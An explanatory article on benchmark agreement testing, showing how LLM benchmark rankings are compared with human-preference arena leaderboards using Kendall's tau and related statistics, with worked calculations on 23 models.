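# Benchmark agreement testing: comparing LLM benchmark rankings with human-preference arenas using Kendall's tau

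## What benchmark agreement testing is and what goes into it

Benchmark agreement testing checks a benchmark for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by comparing its ranking of models with one from a source that people already trust. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and most readers use it to see how the models rank. If the two rankings are similar, the benchmark's builder can argue that the scores measure something real, but a large difference needs explaining.

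The test requires a set of models' scores on the benchmark being examined, called the target benchmark, and a trusted ranking to compare them with, called the reference ranking. It compares only the models that appear in both, often a much smaller group than either list. The result is a single number for agreement, usually Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1.

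*Language Equality has a Price* (August 2026) is a small example with all these parts. It measures how well models hold a multi-turn conversation in European languages and compares the resulting ranking with four others. The study covers nine models, but the comparison uses only five, which make ten pairs. Tau was 0.60 against LMArena, the former name of the largest site where people vote between two anonymous answers. This means eight pairs were in the same order and two were reversed. Tau was 0.40 against GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.00 against BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web. This pattern is roughly what one would hope for from a test of conversation, but the evidence is weak. A random ordering of five models reaches a tau of 0.60 or higher about 12% of the time, and the paper rightly treats its values as descriptive.

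### What people use it for

People mostly run the test to show that a new benchmark measures what a trusted one does. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), a typical example, presents ArxivRollBench, a benchmark with private questions meant to expose models whose public scores overstate their ability. To check that the questions measure something of interest, the paper compares its ranking with that of Chatbot Arena (the same voting site under its original name). Two of the benchmark's three question types, sequencing and prediction, reached a Spearman correlation of up to 0.70. Spearman correlation uses the models' ranks, while Kendall's tau uses pairs of models, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

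Researchers also use agreement testing to check short versions of benchmarks, which they build because running a full benchmark on every new model takes time and money. The short version has to rank models as the full one does, so the reference is the original benchmark and no arena is needed. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which has LLMs generate the cheaper benchmark, tests whether the generated benchmark agrees when the original ranks one model above another. It repeats the check on held-out models, which matters because a short version can fit the models used to build it and fail on the next one. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) shows how to convert tau into the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is (1 − τ)/2. A tau of 0.90 against the full benchmark therefore means that the short version gets one pair in twenty wrong.

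Some benchmark builders hope for low agreement, because strong agreement with existing benchmarks would undermine a claim to measure something those benchmarks miss. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) cites two examples from 2024: a benchmark of how well models rank statements by plausibility, and Holmes, which tests linguistic competence. The builders of both reported low agreement with established benchmarks as a sign that theirs was different. But as Perlitz and colleagues point out, low agreement can show that a benchmark is different without showing that it is valid for its own purpose, and a benchmark whose scores are mostly noise will also have low agreement with others.

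### How an arena makes a ranking

An arena ranks models using people's votes. On the largest one, now called Arena, a visitor types any prompt and receives side-by-side answers from two models that the site picks and labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The names appear only after the vote. In another mode, visitors choose the two models themselves, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes those votes and any cast after the voter knows the names.

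Chatbot Arena asks people to compare two answers instead of giving each a mark out of ten. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' own description of the site, explains that a large crowd will not share one grading scheme, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Quite often, though, people have no preference. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 votes on 53 models that the site collected between April and July 2025. Model A won 35.8% of the votes, Model B won 36.7%, and 27.5% were ties, including "both bad" votes.

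To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. Write $\xi_m$ for the strength of model $m$. The probability that $m$ beats another model $m'$ is then

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

If the two models have equal strengths, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as $m$ becomes stronger relative to its opponent. Predictions depend only on the difference in strength, so adding the same constant to every strength changes nothing, and Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero. Logistic regression then finds the strengths that make the observed votes as likely as possible. Two models don't have to be compared directly, because the fit can compare them through opponents they share. This assumes that strength lies along one line,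 so the Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

In the period that Chiang and colleagues describe, Arena more often drew pairs of similar strength, where the outcome is least certain. To keep the most frequent match-ups from dominating the fit, they weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, so that the scores come out as if every pair had been drawn equally often.

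The numbers on the public leaderboard look like chess ratings, and for a historical reason. The site first reported Elo ratings, the chess system, in which a player's rating moves after every game. Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley-Terry strengths because these are better suited to statistical estimation, but the familiar scale stayed. On it, a gap of 400 points stands for odds of ten to one. For two models with ratings $R_m$ and $R_{m'}$ the formula becomes

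$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_m - R_{m'})/400}}$$

For a gap of 100 points, the power is $10^{-0.25}$, or about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64. So a model 100 points ahead should take 64% of the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. If 27.5% of votes are ties, as in the 2025 data, the model should get about 50 outright wins and 22 losses in every hundred votes.

This conversion is useful for reading a leaderboard because gaps at the top are small. On the Text board that Arena (2026) dated 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and the second-place model had 1,520, which gives the leader an expected win rate of 51% between the two. The fifteenth model, at 1,493, should still win about 45% of its battles against the leader, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should win about 22%.

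Each score also comes with a confidence interval, the range in which the true value plausibly lies given the number of votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the site's open-source ranking code, includes a sample table from the July 2025 data release. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with a rating of 1,124 and a 95% interval from 1,118 to 1,131, followed by an earlier preview of the same model at 1,098 (1,082 to 1,114) and Grok 4 at 1,093 (1,078 to 1,108). First place is secure because Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies entirely above the other two, but the order of second and third is highly uncertain because their intervals overlap almost entirely. These ratings are about 400 points lower than those on the current leaderboard, but this doesn't reflect a difference in quality, because the zero point is arbitrary and only gaps between ratings from the same fit are meaningful.

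The intervals get very wide when a model has few votes. The French-language version of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) from 15 December ranked a model from xAI first with 1,518 points, give or take 33, based on 377 votes. Its rank spread was 1 to 23, meaning its true rank could be anywhere in that range. Arena had introduced the spread a month earlier, together with a "raw rank" that sorts models by score and allows no ties. An agreement test that uses only the raw rank leaves out this uncertainty.

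### Why arenas became the usual reference

Arenas were meant to improve on benchmarks that are mostly fixed lists of questions with known answers. Chiang and colleagues argued that closed questions miss the open-ended way people use chatbots, and that for many complex tasks nobody can write down a single correct answer. They also argued that fixed test sets leak into training data over time, which inflates the scores of models that have seen the questions. An arena avoids much of this because visitors bring new prompts every day and vote for the answer they prefer. Chiang and colleagues also compared the crowd's votes with those of expert raters and found good agreement.

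Chatbot Arena is also used as a reference because of its reputation, which perhaps matters more than it should. By early 2024 the site had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, and leading developers cited its leaderboard. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* acknowledges that Chatbot Arena has limits in interpretability, transparency and reproducibility, but uses it anyway because it is one of the most widely regarded benchmarks and relatively hard to fool. A reference ranking is useful only if readers accept it, and readers had accepted this one. Their acceptance doesn't show that the votes are reliable, and critics have questioned both the votes and the way the leaderboard is put together.

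An arena is awkward to use while developing a model, though, partly because it is slow. In early 2024, the whole site collected 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, and each model on the board had about 8,000 on average. Traffic has grown a great deal since, but under Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model still needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it is listed. The public board takes only models that are generally available or about to be. Developers can submit unreleased models under an anonymous label and see the results privately, which helps a company with a few candidates but not a researcher who wants to compare forty training runs within a few days.

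Benchmark builders therefore want a substitute that runs in an afternoon and produces the same results as an arena. The usual approach is to have models answer a fixed set of open-ended prompts and to replace the human voter with an LLM judge, a language model that decides which answer is better. An early example is MT-Bench, a series of multi-turn questions for which GPT-4 can act as judge. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes LLM judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very costly to obtain. But a judge's verdicts only estimate what people would prefer, so builders need evidence that the estimates are good, and agreement with an arena is the most natural evidence to use.

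### BenchBench and the attempt at common rules

Researchers were comparing benchmarks with one another well before anyone wrote down how to do it. Perlitz and colleagues collect many examples. In 2021 one group compared many question-answering datasets, found high agreement, and concluded that the field needed no more of them. In 2023 another group compared benchmarks of compositionality, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that they did not agree with one another. That study used Kendall's tau and called anything above 0.7 high. A third group validated its new benchmark against AlpacaEval, an established test of instruction following, using six models in three sizes. Each choice can be defended, but the results cannot be compared directly because each group picked its own models, reference and threshold for high agreement.

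Perlitz and colleagues named the practice in July 2024. They gathered results up to January 2024 for over 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, and reran the comparison while varying one decision at a time. Changing only the models, the reference or the threshold could change the conclusion about the same benchmark. They proposed rules for the practice, including the use of a combined reference built from several benchmarks.

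They also released BenchBench, which consists of a Python package that runs the test and a leaderboard that ranks benchmarks. The user of the package chooses the reference benchmarks, runs a recommended set of models on the target benchmark, and enters the scores. The package then produces a report. The leaderboard ranks benchmarks by how well they agree with the chosen references, using random subsets of 20 models by default. Results that users upload to the package join the pool of references, so the authors expected both the package and the leaderboard to improve over time.

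Public traces suggest that this has happened only in part. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, listed the paper in 2025 under its original title, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*. The software progressed more slowly. In March 2025 IBM's code repository, *BenchBench Package*, had four contributors and no numbered release, so users had to copy the code and install it by hand. By May 2025 the files for the leaderboard, IBM's *benchbench* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had not changed for about six months, although the page still ran. An old snapshot is fairly easy to update, because the code is under the permissive MIT licence and new results are added as a simple table file with the date in its name. But the paper's data stop in January 2024, so anyone testing today's models has to supply their own reference.

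Measuring agreement between benchmarks has spread faster than standards for how to do it. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a later framework for judging benchmarks, computes Kendall's tau between every pair of benchmarks within a field. Among its mathematics benchmarks, OlympiadBench and OmniMath reach 0.99, so one of them was nearly redundant for ranking the models in that study. AIME 2024, built from a mathematics competition for school students, agrees with the others at only about 0.62 to 0.71. Papers from the same year still differ over which coefficient to report, and a comparison may still include only five models.

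### Arena in late 2026

Papers use three names for the same voting platform, which has been renamed twice. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. In September 2024, LMSYS moved it to its own website, where it took the name LMArena (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became a company in 2025. On 28 January 2026, according to the date on its blog, LMArena renamed itself Arena, explaining that it had outgrown the "LM". The company also sells evaluations to businesses and model developers, a service that Arena (2026) dates to September 2025.

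Arena's *$100M in eight months*, from June 2026, reports over 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly visitors. The vote total includes images, video and much else, so it is the wrong number to quote in an agreement test. The natural reference for an ordinary chat benchmark is the Text board, which had 9,241,799 votes covering 427 models in late November. Since each vote involves two models, that is about 43,000 votes per model on average, more than five times the figure from early 2024.

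Besides Text, Arena has boards for web development, search, documents and images as input, several for generating or editing pictures and video, and two for agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Agent Arena, which opened in June, draws on behaviour during real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. The Alignment Index, added in October, tracks failures such as unauthorised actions. One of the agent scores relies on an LLM judge to decide whether a failed command was the model's fault. A researcher who uses an agent board as the reference is therefore not comparing a benchmark with human votes alone.

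The Text board's votes have changed too. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models, and since 12 May those votes have counted towards the rankings. They come from longer and harder prompts, more of which concern coding. Arena found that people in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been chatting with, so it added a correction for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. Over the following month it also added the votes from March to May, warning that scores might shift slightly. Two comparisons with Arena may therefore use different rankings even if both use the same board, because the data were downloaded a few weeks apart.

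## Calculating Kendall's tau from two leaderboards

Kendall's tau uses only the order of the models on the two leaderboards and ignores how far apart their scores are. Pairs that both rankings put in the same order are called concordant, and pairs in opposite orders discordant. A set of $n$ models has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so with $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant ones the definition of tau becomes

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

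Tau is easiest to interpret through $p$, the probability that both rankings put a random pair of models in the same order. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008), a paper about comparing search systems, gives tau as $2p - 1$. The $(1 - \tau)/2$ rule for the share of discordant pairs follows from this, so a tau of 0.8 means the rankings disagree on one pair in ten. The number of discordant pairs, $D$, is also the minimum number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other.

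### Six models by hand

The worked examples use a table from *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025). The paper introduces AlignEval, a benchmark that scores models on how well they judge answers instead of how well they write them, and compares it and several older benchmarks with Chatbot Arena. The table gives 23 models' Arena ranks on 18 April 2025 and ten columns of benchmark scores. The ranks are style-controlled, meaning Arena's statistical model has removed the estimated effect of answer length and formatting.

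The target benchmark is Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. An LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and a higher score is better. Six models from the middle of the table make 15 pairs, few enough to count by hand. Comparing each model only with those below it, from the top down, covers every pair once.

| Model | Arena rank | Arena-Hard score | Concordant | Discordant | Tied |
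|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-3.1-405b | 22 | 65.7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 37 | 62.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 37 | 74.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| claude-3.5-haiku | 38 | 72.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| llama-3.1-70b | 56 | 56.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gemma-2-27b | 58 | 51.5 | – | – | – |

In the first row, llama-3.1-405b has the best Arena rank of the six models, but gpt-4o-mini and claude-3.5-haiku beat it on Arena-Hard. Two of its pairs are therefore discordant, and the other three are concordant. The second row has a tie because llama-3.3-70b and gpt-4o-mini share rank 37. In total, 11 pairs are concordant, 3 are discordant and 1 is tied, so tau is (11 − 3)/15, or 0.53.

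The most common mistake at this step is getting the sign wrong. The best Arena rank is the lowest number, while the best Arena-Hard score is the highest, so software given the two columns as printed will return a negative tau. Reversing the sign of one column fixes this.

### The full set

Repeating this count for all 23 models covers 253 pairs. For each model, the last column of the table below gives the number of models that rank below it in Arena but score higher on Arena-Hard.

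| Model | Arena rank | Arena-Hard score | Discordant pairs with models below |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.0-flash | 10 | 83.0 | 0 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 15 | 80.3 | 0 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 17 | 76.0 | 2 |
| claude-3.5-sonnet | 18 | 75.5 | 2 |
| llama-3.1-405b | 22 | 65.7 | 5 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 37 | 62.9 | 4 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 37 | 74.5 | 2 |
| claude-3.5-haiku | 38 | 72.1 | 2 |
| gemini-1.5-flash | 41 | 80.2 | 0 |
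| qwen-2.5-72b | 51 | 77.4 | 0 |
| llama-3.1-70b | 56 | 56.7 | 2 |
| gemma-2-27b | 58 | 51.5 | 3 |
| llama-3-70b | 65 | 51.9 | 2 |
| mistral-small-24b | 71 | 70.3 | 0 |
| qwen-2-72b | 73 | 59.2 | 0 |
| gemma-2-9b | 74 | 40.5 | 0 |
| qwen-1.5-72b | 92 | 36.3 | 0 |
| llama-3-8b | 96 | 21.3 | 3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 100 | 26.3 | 2 |
| llama-3.1-8b | 103 | 28.7 | 0 |
| qwen-1.5-32b | 104 | 27.5 | 0 |
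| gemma-2-2b | 110 | 18.9 | 0 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 119 | 16.1 | 0 |

The column adds up to 29 discordant pairs. One of the 253 pairs is tied, which leaves 223 concordant pairs, so tau is (223 − 29)/253, or 0.77. Tau was much lower for the six models on the same benchmark and arena, mainly because they are closer together in strength.

It helps to check which pairs are discordant before quoting tau. Here, three models account for 17 of the 29 discordant pairs. Arena-Hard places gemini-1.5-flash and qwen-2.5-72b each above six models that beat them in the arena, and mistral-small-24b above five. A benchmark with small errors spread across all the models could also have a tau of 0.77, but its builder would need to fix a different problem.

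### Ties

The formula above is known as tau-a. It counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant but keeps it in the denominator, so a ranking with ties can never reach 1. With one tie among the six models, the highest possible tau-a is 14/15. Tau-b corrects for this. If $N$ is the number of pairs, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second ranking,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

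For the six models this is $8/\sqrt{14 \times 15}$, or 0.55 instead of 0.53. For all 23 models the correction changes only the third decimal place.

Vigna (2014) explains the square root in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*. Each ranking can be written as a vector with one entry per pair of models: +1 if the first model is ahead, −1 if it is behind, and 0 for a tie. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives $C - D$. Dividing that by the product of the vectors' Euclidean lengths, which is where the square root comes from, gives the cosine of the angle between them, and this is tau-b. It equals 1 only if the two rankings agree on every pair, including which pairs are tied, so a tie in just one ranking keeps it below 1.

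SciPy, Python's standard scientific library, computes tau-b by default and has no separate tau-a, because the two are identical when there are no ties. A "Kendall's tau" that a paper calculated in Python is therefore probably tau-b.

The bigger decision is whether to allow ties. The Arena ranks in this table can tie, but the underlying scores seldom do, so the same leaderboard on the same day can give two values of tau. If gpt-4o-mini scores slightly higher than llama-3.3-70b, the six models have 12 concordant and 3 discordant pairs, and tau is 0.60. If llama-3.3-70b scores slightly higher, tau is 0.47. With 23 models, the same choice moves tau only between 0.76 and 0.77. Ranking by score avoids the tie, but it treats a difference of a fraction of a point as real, even if it is well within random error.

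The target benchmark also produces ties, especially when it is short. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ranks 20 models on mathematics benchmarks of 30 questions each. With one attempt per question, only 31 different scores are possible, so some of the 20 models will almost certainly tie. The paper therefore allows ties in its reference ranking and reports tau-b throughout.

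Rounding also creates ties that the data don't contain. In a ten-item example from *tau* (2019), a documentation page for the R package ircor, rounding both sets of scores to one decimal place raises tau-b from 0.20 to 0.25. Similarly, the style-controlled Arena-Hard scores in the table of 23 models tie gemini-2.0-flash with gpt-4o-2024-05-13 at 73.3, and gemini-2.0-flash-lite with qwen-2.5-72b at 69.0. Spearman's correlation between these printed scores and the Arena ranks is 0.886, but Liu and colleagues report 0.882. Breaking the two ties in one particular way gives 0.882, so they presumably used unrounded scores. It is better to use unrounded scores when they are available.

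### Spearman and Pearson correlations

Many papers report a Spearman correlation instead of tau. It starts from the number of places $d$ by which each model's position differs between the two rankings. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman correlations are usually higher than tau on the same data. For Arena-Hard and the 23 models, Liu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.905, while tau for the same two rankings is 0.77. A reader who mistakes 0.905 for tau would conclude that the rankings disagree on fewer than one pair of models in twenty, when they disagree on more than one in nine.

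The two coefficients can also give different answers about which benchmark is better. The table below adds three columns from the same paper. "GPT-4o judge" uses the Arena-Hard prompts with GPT-4o as the judge and a simpler instruction. AlpacaEval is another benchmark with an LLM judge, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The Spearman figures are as published, and the others are calculated from the printed scores.

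| Target benchmark | Discordant pairs | Tau-b | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 33 | 0.73 | 0.911 |
| Arena-Hard | 29 | 0.77 | 0.905 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 35 | 0.72 | 0.882 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 58 | 0.54 | 0.746 |

The GPT-4o judge agrees best with the arena by Spearman's coefficient, but Arena-Hard agrees best by tau. They differ because Spearman squares the displacements, so one model that moves six places counts as much as 36 models that move one place each. Arena-Hard reverses fewer pairs, but it moves five models by more than four places, while the GPT-4o judge moves four models that far. Both coefficients are valid, and the gap between these two benchmarks is small enough that random error could account for it. But a builder who computes both coefficients can choose which benchmark ranks first by reporting only the more flattering one.

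Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. This keeps information about the gaps between models that is lost in ranking, which is useful because misordering two nearly equal models matters less than misordering a strong one and a weak one. However, one outlying model can decide the result. Suppose four models have arena scores of 1,300, 1,305, 1,310 and 1,315 and benchmark scores of 83, 82, 81 and 80, and a fifth, much weaker model has 1,000 and 40. The benchmark ranks the four stronger models in exactly the reverse order, yet the Pearson correlation is 0.99, while Spearman is 0 and tau is −0.20.

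Real benchmarks are rarely that extreme. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* compares the two coefficients across many pairs of benchmarks and subsets of models, and fits a line through the results:

$$\text{Pearson} = 0.86\,\tau + 0.21$$

The fit is fairly tight, with an $r^2$ of 0.85. The gap between Pearson and tau shrinks as tau rises, from 0.21 at a tau of zero to 0.18 at 0.2 and 0.10 at 0.8, so the paper's description of Pearson as about 0.2 higher than tau is accurate only when tau is low. At a tau of 1 the line gives an impossible Pearson correlation of 1.07, so it is only good for rough conversions in the middle of the range. By this line, a Pearson correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a tau of about 0.80, and a Pearson of 0.80 to about 0.69. A 2021 comparison of question-answering datasets used 0.8 as the cutoff for both rank and score correlations, which made the test on scores easier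 to pass.

For a single benchmark the difference can be much larger than the line suggests. *Project MPG* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines several public question sets into one score, meant as a quick and cheap estimate of a model's place in Chatbot Arena. Its scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the arena's scores, but the ranks have a Pearson correlation of only 0.69, which is the same thing as a Spearman correlation. The paper reports the opposite pattern for MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice test, with 0.77 for scores and 0.85 for ranks. Project MPG therefore predicts arena scores better than MMLU does, but predicts arena ranks less well.

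The abstract reports only the score correlation. The version published in April 2025, *Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025), keeps the 0.92 and omits the rank correlations. The preprint lists 14 models, but the p-value beside the rank correlation fits a sample of 13, and the one beside the score correlation fits only nine or ten. The two figures may therefore cover different sets of models, which could explain some of the gap between 0.92 and 0.69.

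Tau is usually the better main statistic for an agreement test, because most people use a leaderboard to decide which of two models is better, and tau measures how often the benchmark ranks the pair correctly. Pearson is a useful second statistic when the builder wants to predict arena scores and has plotted the points to check for outliers.

### What unrelated rankings would give

Two rankings that have nothing to do with each other will rarely have a tau of exactly zero. To see how far chance alone can take it, suppose that every order of the models on the target benchmark is equally likely. Add the models to the benchmark's ranking one at a time, in the order of the reference ranking. The $k$-th model to arrive is equally likely to land in any of $k$ positions, so it creates anything from 0 to $k-1$ discordant pairs with the models already there. A number spread evenly over that range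 has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$. The arrivals are independent, so their variances add up to $n(n-1)(2n+5)/72$ for the total $D$. Without ties, tau equals $1 - 4D/(n(n-1))$, which gives it a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

This is 0.41 for 5 models, 0.25 for 10 and 0.16 for 20. Quadrupling the number of models roughly halves it.

With very few models, counting the possible orders directly is better. Five models have 120 possible orders, of which 14 give a tau of at least 0.6, 5 give at least 0.8, and one gives 1. The 12% chance for the language benchmark with five models is 14 out of 120. In a two-sided test, which also counts surprisingly negative values, even a tau of 0.8 from five models isn't significant at the usual 5% level. For larger sets, a normal curve is a good approximation, and the two-sided 5% cutoff is about 0.49 for 10 models and 0.32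 for 20.

SciPy's *Kendall's tau test* explains that the library can calculate the p-value exactly for moderate samples without ties, but uses an approximation when there are ties. A permutation test addresses this by shuffling one column many times, recomputing tau each time, and counting how often the shuffled value is at least as extreme as the real one.

A significant result, however, shows only that the benchmark orders models better than chance, which hardly anyone doubted. Newer and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost any sensible test will rank them somewhat as the arena does. In the table of 23 models, length-controlled AlpacaEval puts 58 pairs in the wrong order, yet its tau is still about 3.6 standard deviations above zero.

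A ranking can have a statistically significant correlation with the arena without using a benchmark at all. Fifteen of the 23 models have their size in their name, such as the "70b" in llama-3.3-70b, which stands for 70 billion parameters. Ranking those fifteen by size alone gives a tau-b of 0.45 with the arena and a p-value of about 0.02. A new benchmark should beat this kind of baseline, and preferably also the existing benchmarks its users would otherwise choose.

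The standard deviation of tau for unrelated rankings, which is 0.15 for 23 models, is also easy to misuse as an error bar on an observed tau such as Arena-Hard's 0.77. It applies only to rankings with no connection, and Arena-Hard's ranking is strongly connected to the human-preference ranking, so the uncertainty around 0.77 needs a separate calculation.

### Giving the top of the ranking more weight

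Tau gives a mistake between the best two models the same weight as one between the worst two. Leaderboard readers usually care more about the top, and search-engine researchers ran into the same problem years earlier. Yilmaz and colleagues give an example from TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. A shortcut for scoring the systems had a fairly high tau of 0.73 with the full evaluation. Tau was 0.96 among the ten worst systems but −0.38 among the ten best, so the shortcut was nearly useless for finding the best system.

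Their alternative is AP correlation, named after average precision, a standard measure of search quality. Go down the target benchmark's ranking from the second place. At each position $i$, count the models above it that the reference ranking also puts above it, and call this $C(i)$. Then

$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

AP correlation weights every position equally in its average, but a model in third place has only two models above it, so one mistake there removes half of that position's credit. One mistake in 23rd place removes only 1/22 of that position's credit. For eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8, the rankings 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 and 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6 each have five discordant pairs and a tau of 0.64. AP correlation is 0.24 for the first ranking, which has its mistakes at the top, and 0.77 for the second, which has them at the bottom.

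If mistakes are equally likely everywhere in the ranking, AP correlation and tau have the same expected value. For Arena-Hard and the 23 models, AP correlation is about 0.69 and tau is 0.77, which suggests that mistakes are more common near the top. This is consistent with the table, where Arena-Hard ranks gemini-1.5-flash and qwen-2.5-72b third and fourth, while the arena ranks them ninth and tenth.

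AP correlation is not symmetric, so the user has to choose which ranking is the reference, although averaging the two directions removes the need to choose. The original version doesn't allow ties. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (2017) extends it to handle them.

Vigna adds weights to tau-b, which already handles ties. The model in first place gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and each pair of models counts in proportion to the sum of their weights. If neither ranking is clearly more authoritative, the calculation uses the positions from each in turn and averages the two results.

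His test case was English Wikipedia, which had about four million pages. Ranking pages by the number of links they receive and by PageRank, Google's original measure of importance, produced very similar top-20 lists, but tau was only 0.75 because of noise among millions of obscure pages. Weighted tau was 0.95. The weighted version also helped identify "closeness" as a bad measure. The closeness ranking, which put a remix album and several small villages at the top, had a tau of 0.92 with a sensible ranking but a weighted tau of only 0.28.

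On the 23 models, though, Vigna's version is about 0.82, higher than plain tau, while AP correlation was lower. Both give more weight to the top ranks but distribute it differently. Arena-Hard ranks the arena's best two models correctly against each other and against every other model, and its errors start in third place. Pairs that include one of those two models carry 17% of the weight in plain tau, 29% in AP correlation and 46% in Vigna's version, so in Vigna's version the two correct placements outweigh most of the errors just below them. A paper that reports a "top-weighted tau" therefore needs to name the version and also report plain tau.

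## Choosing which models to compare

Tau depends heavily on which models are compared, because some pairs are much easier to order than others. Almost any benchmark will rank a new flagship model above a small one from two years earlier, but two flagships from the same month could be ranked in either order. Tau will therefore be higher for a set with many easy pairs than for a set of close competitors, even with the same benchmark and arena.

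### One pair of rankings, many taus

The 23 models from Liu and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Every row below uses the same Arena ranks and Arena-Hard scores, and only the choice of models changes.

| Models compared | Pairs | Discordant pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 253 | 29 | 0.77 |
| Every second model (12) | 66 | 7 | 0.79 |
| Top 5 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Top 10 | 45 | 15 | 0.31 |
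| Top 15 | 105 | 24 | 0.53 |
| Top 20 | 190 | 27 | 0.71 |
| Bottom 10 | 45 | 5 | 0.78 |
| Fifth to ninth place | 10 | 7 | −0.50 |

Arena-Hard happens to rank the five best models in the right order, but it does poorly on the ten best because it ranks two of the next five, gemini-1.5-flash and qwen-2.5-72b, much too high. Five models make only ten pairs, so one or two misplaced models can change tau a lot. Depending on which five of the 23 models a researcher picks, tau can range from −0.6 to 1.

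Tau rises steadily as weaker models are added to the top ten. The 13 models below the top ten add 208 pairs, of which only 14 are discordant. Arena-Hard still ranks 15 pairs among the ten best models in the wrong order, but these are now 15 of 253 pairs instead of 15 of 45.

Grouping the 253 pairs by their distance on the Arena leaderboard shows why.

| Places apart in the arena | Pairs | Discordant pairs | Share discordant |
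|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 39 | 12 | 31% |
| 11 to 34 | 83 | 16 | 19% |
| 35 or more | 131 | 1 | 1% |

More than half of the pairs are at least 35 places apart, and Arena-Hard orders all but one of them correctly. (The exception is that it ranks mistral-small-24b above llama-3.1-405b.) Without these easy pairs, tau would be 0.53 instead of 0.77.

Distance in the arena explains only part of the difference in tau. The bottom ten models cover 48 Arena places and have a tau of 0.78, while the top ten cover 41 and have a tau of only 0.31. The more important difference is in the benchmark scores, which range over 54 points for the bottom ten and 20 for the top ten. When scores are that close together, a small error is enough to reverse the order of two models.

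Taking every second model halves the set but keeps its full range, and tau changes little. It is 0.79 for those twelve models and 0.75 for the eleven left out. The average tau over all possible sets of a given size equals tau for the full 23 models, because every pair appears in the same number of sets. Choosing a smaller set at random therefore makes tau vary more but doesn't bias it. The standard deviation of tau is 0.22 across all possible sets of five models and 0.10 across sets of ten.

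### BenchBench's experiments

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, the study behind BenchBench, found the same effects across more than 40 benchmarks. It compared each pair of benchmarks on sets of 5 to 20 models. Some sets were random, and others contained only neighbours in rank, such as the third to the seventh model, from a random part of the ranking. For sets of the same size, the average tau was lower for neighbours than for random sets, and the gap widened as the sets got smaller.

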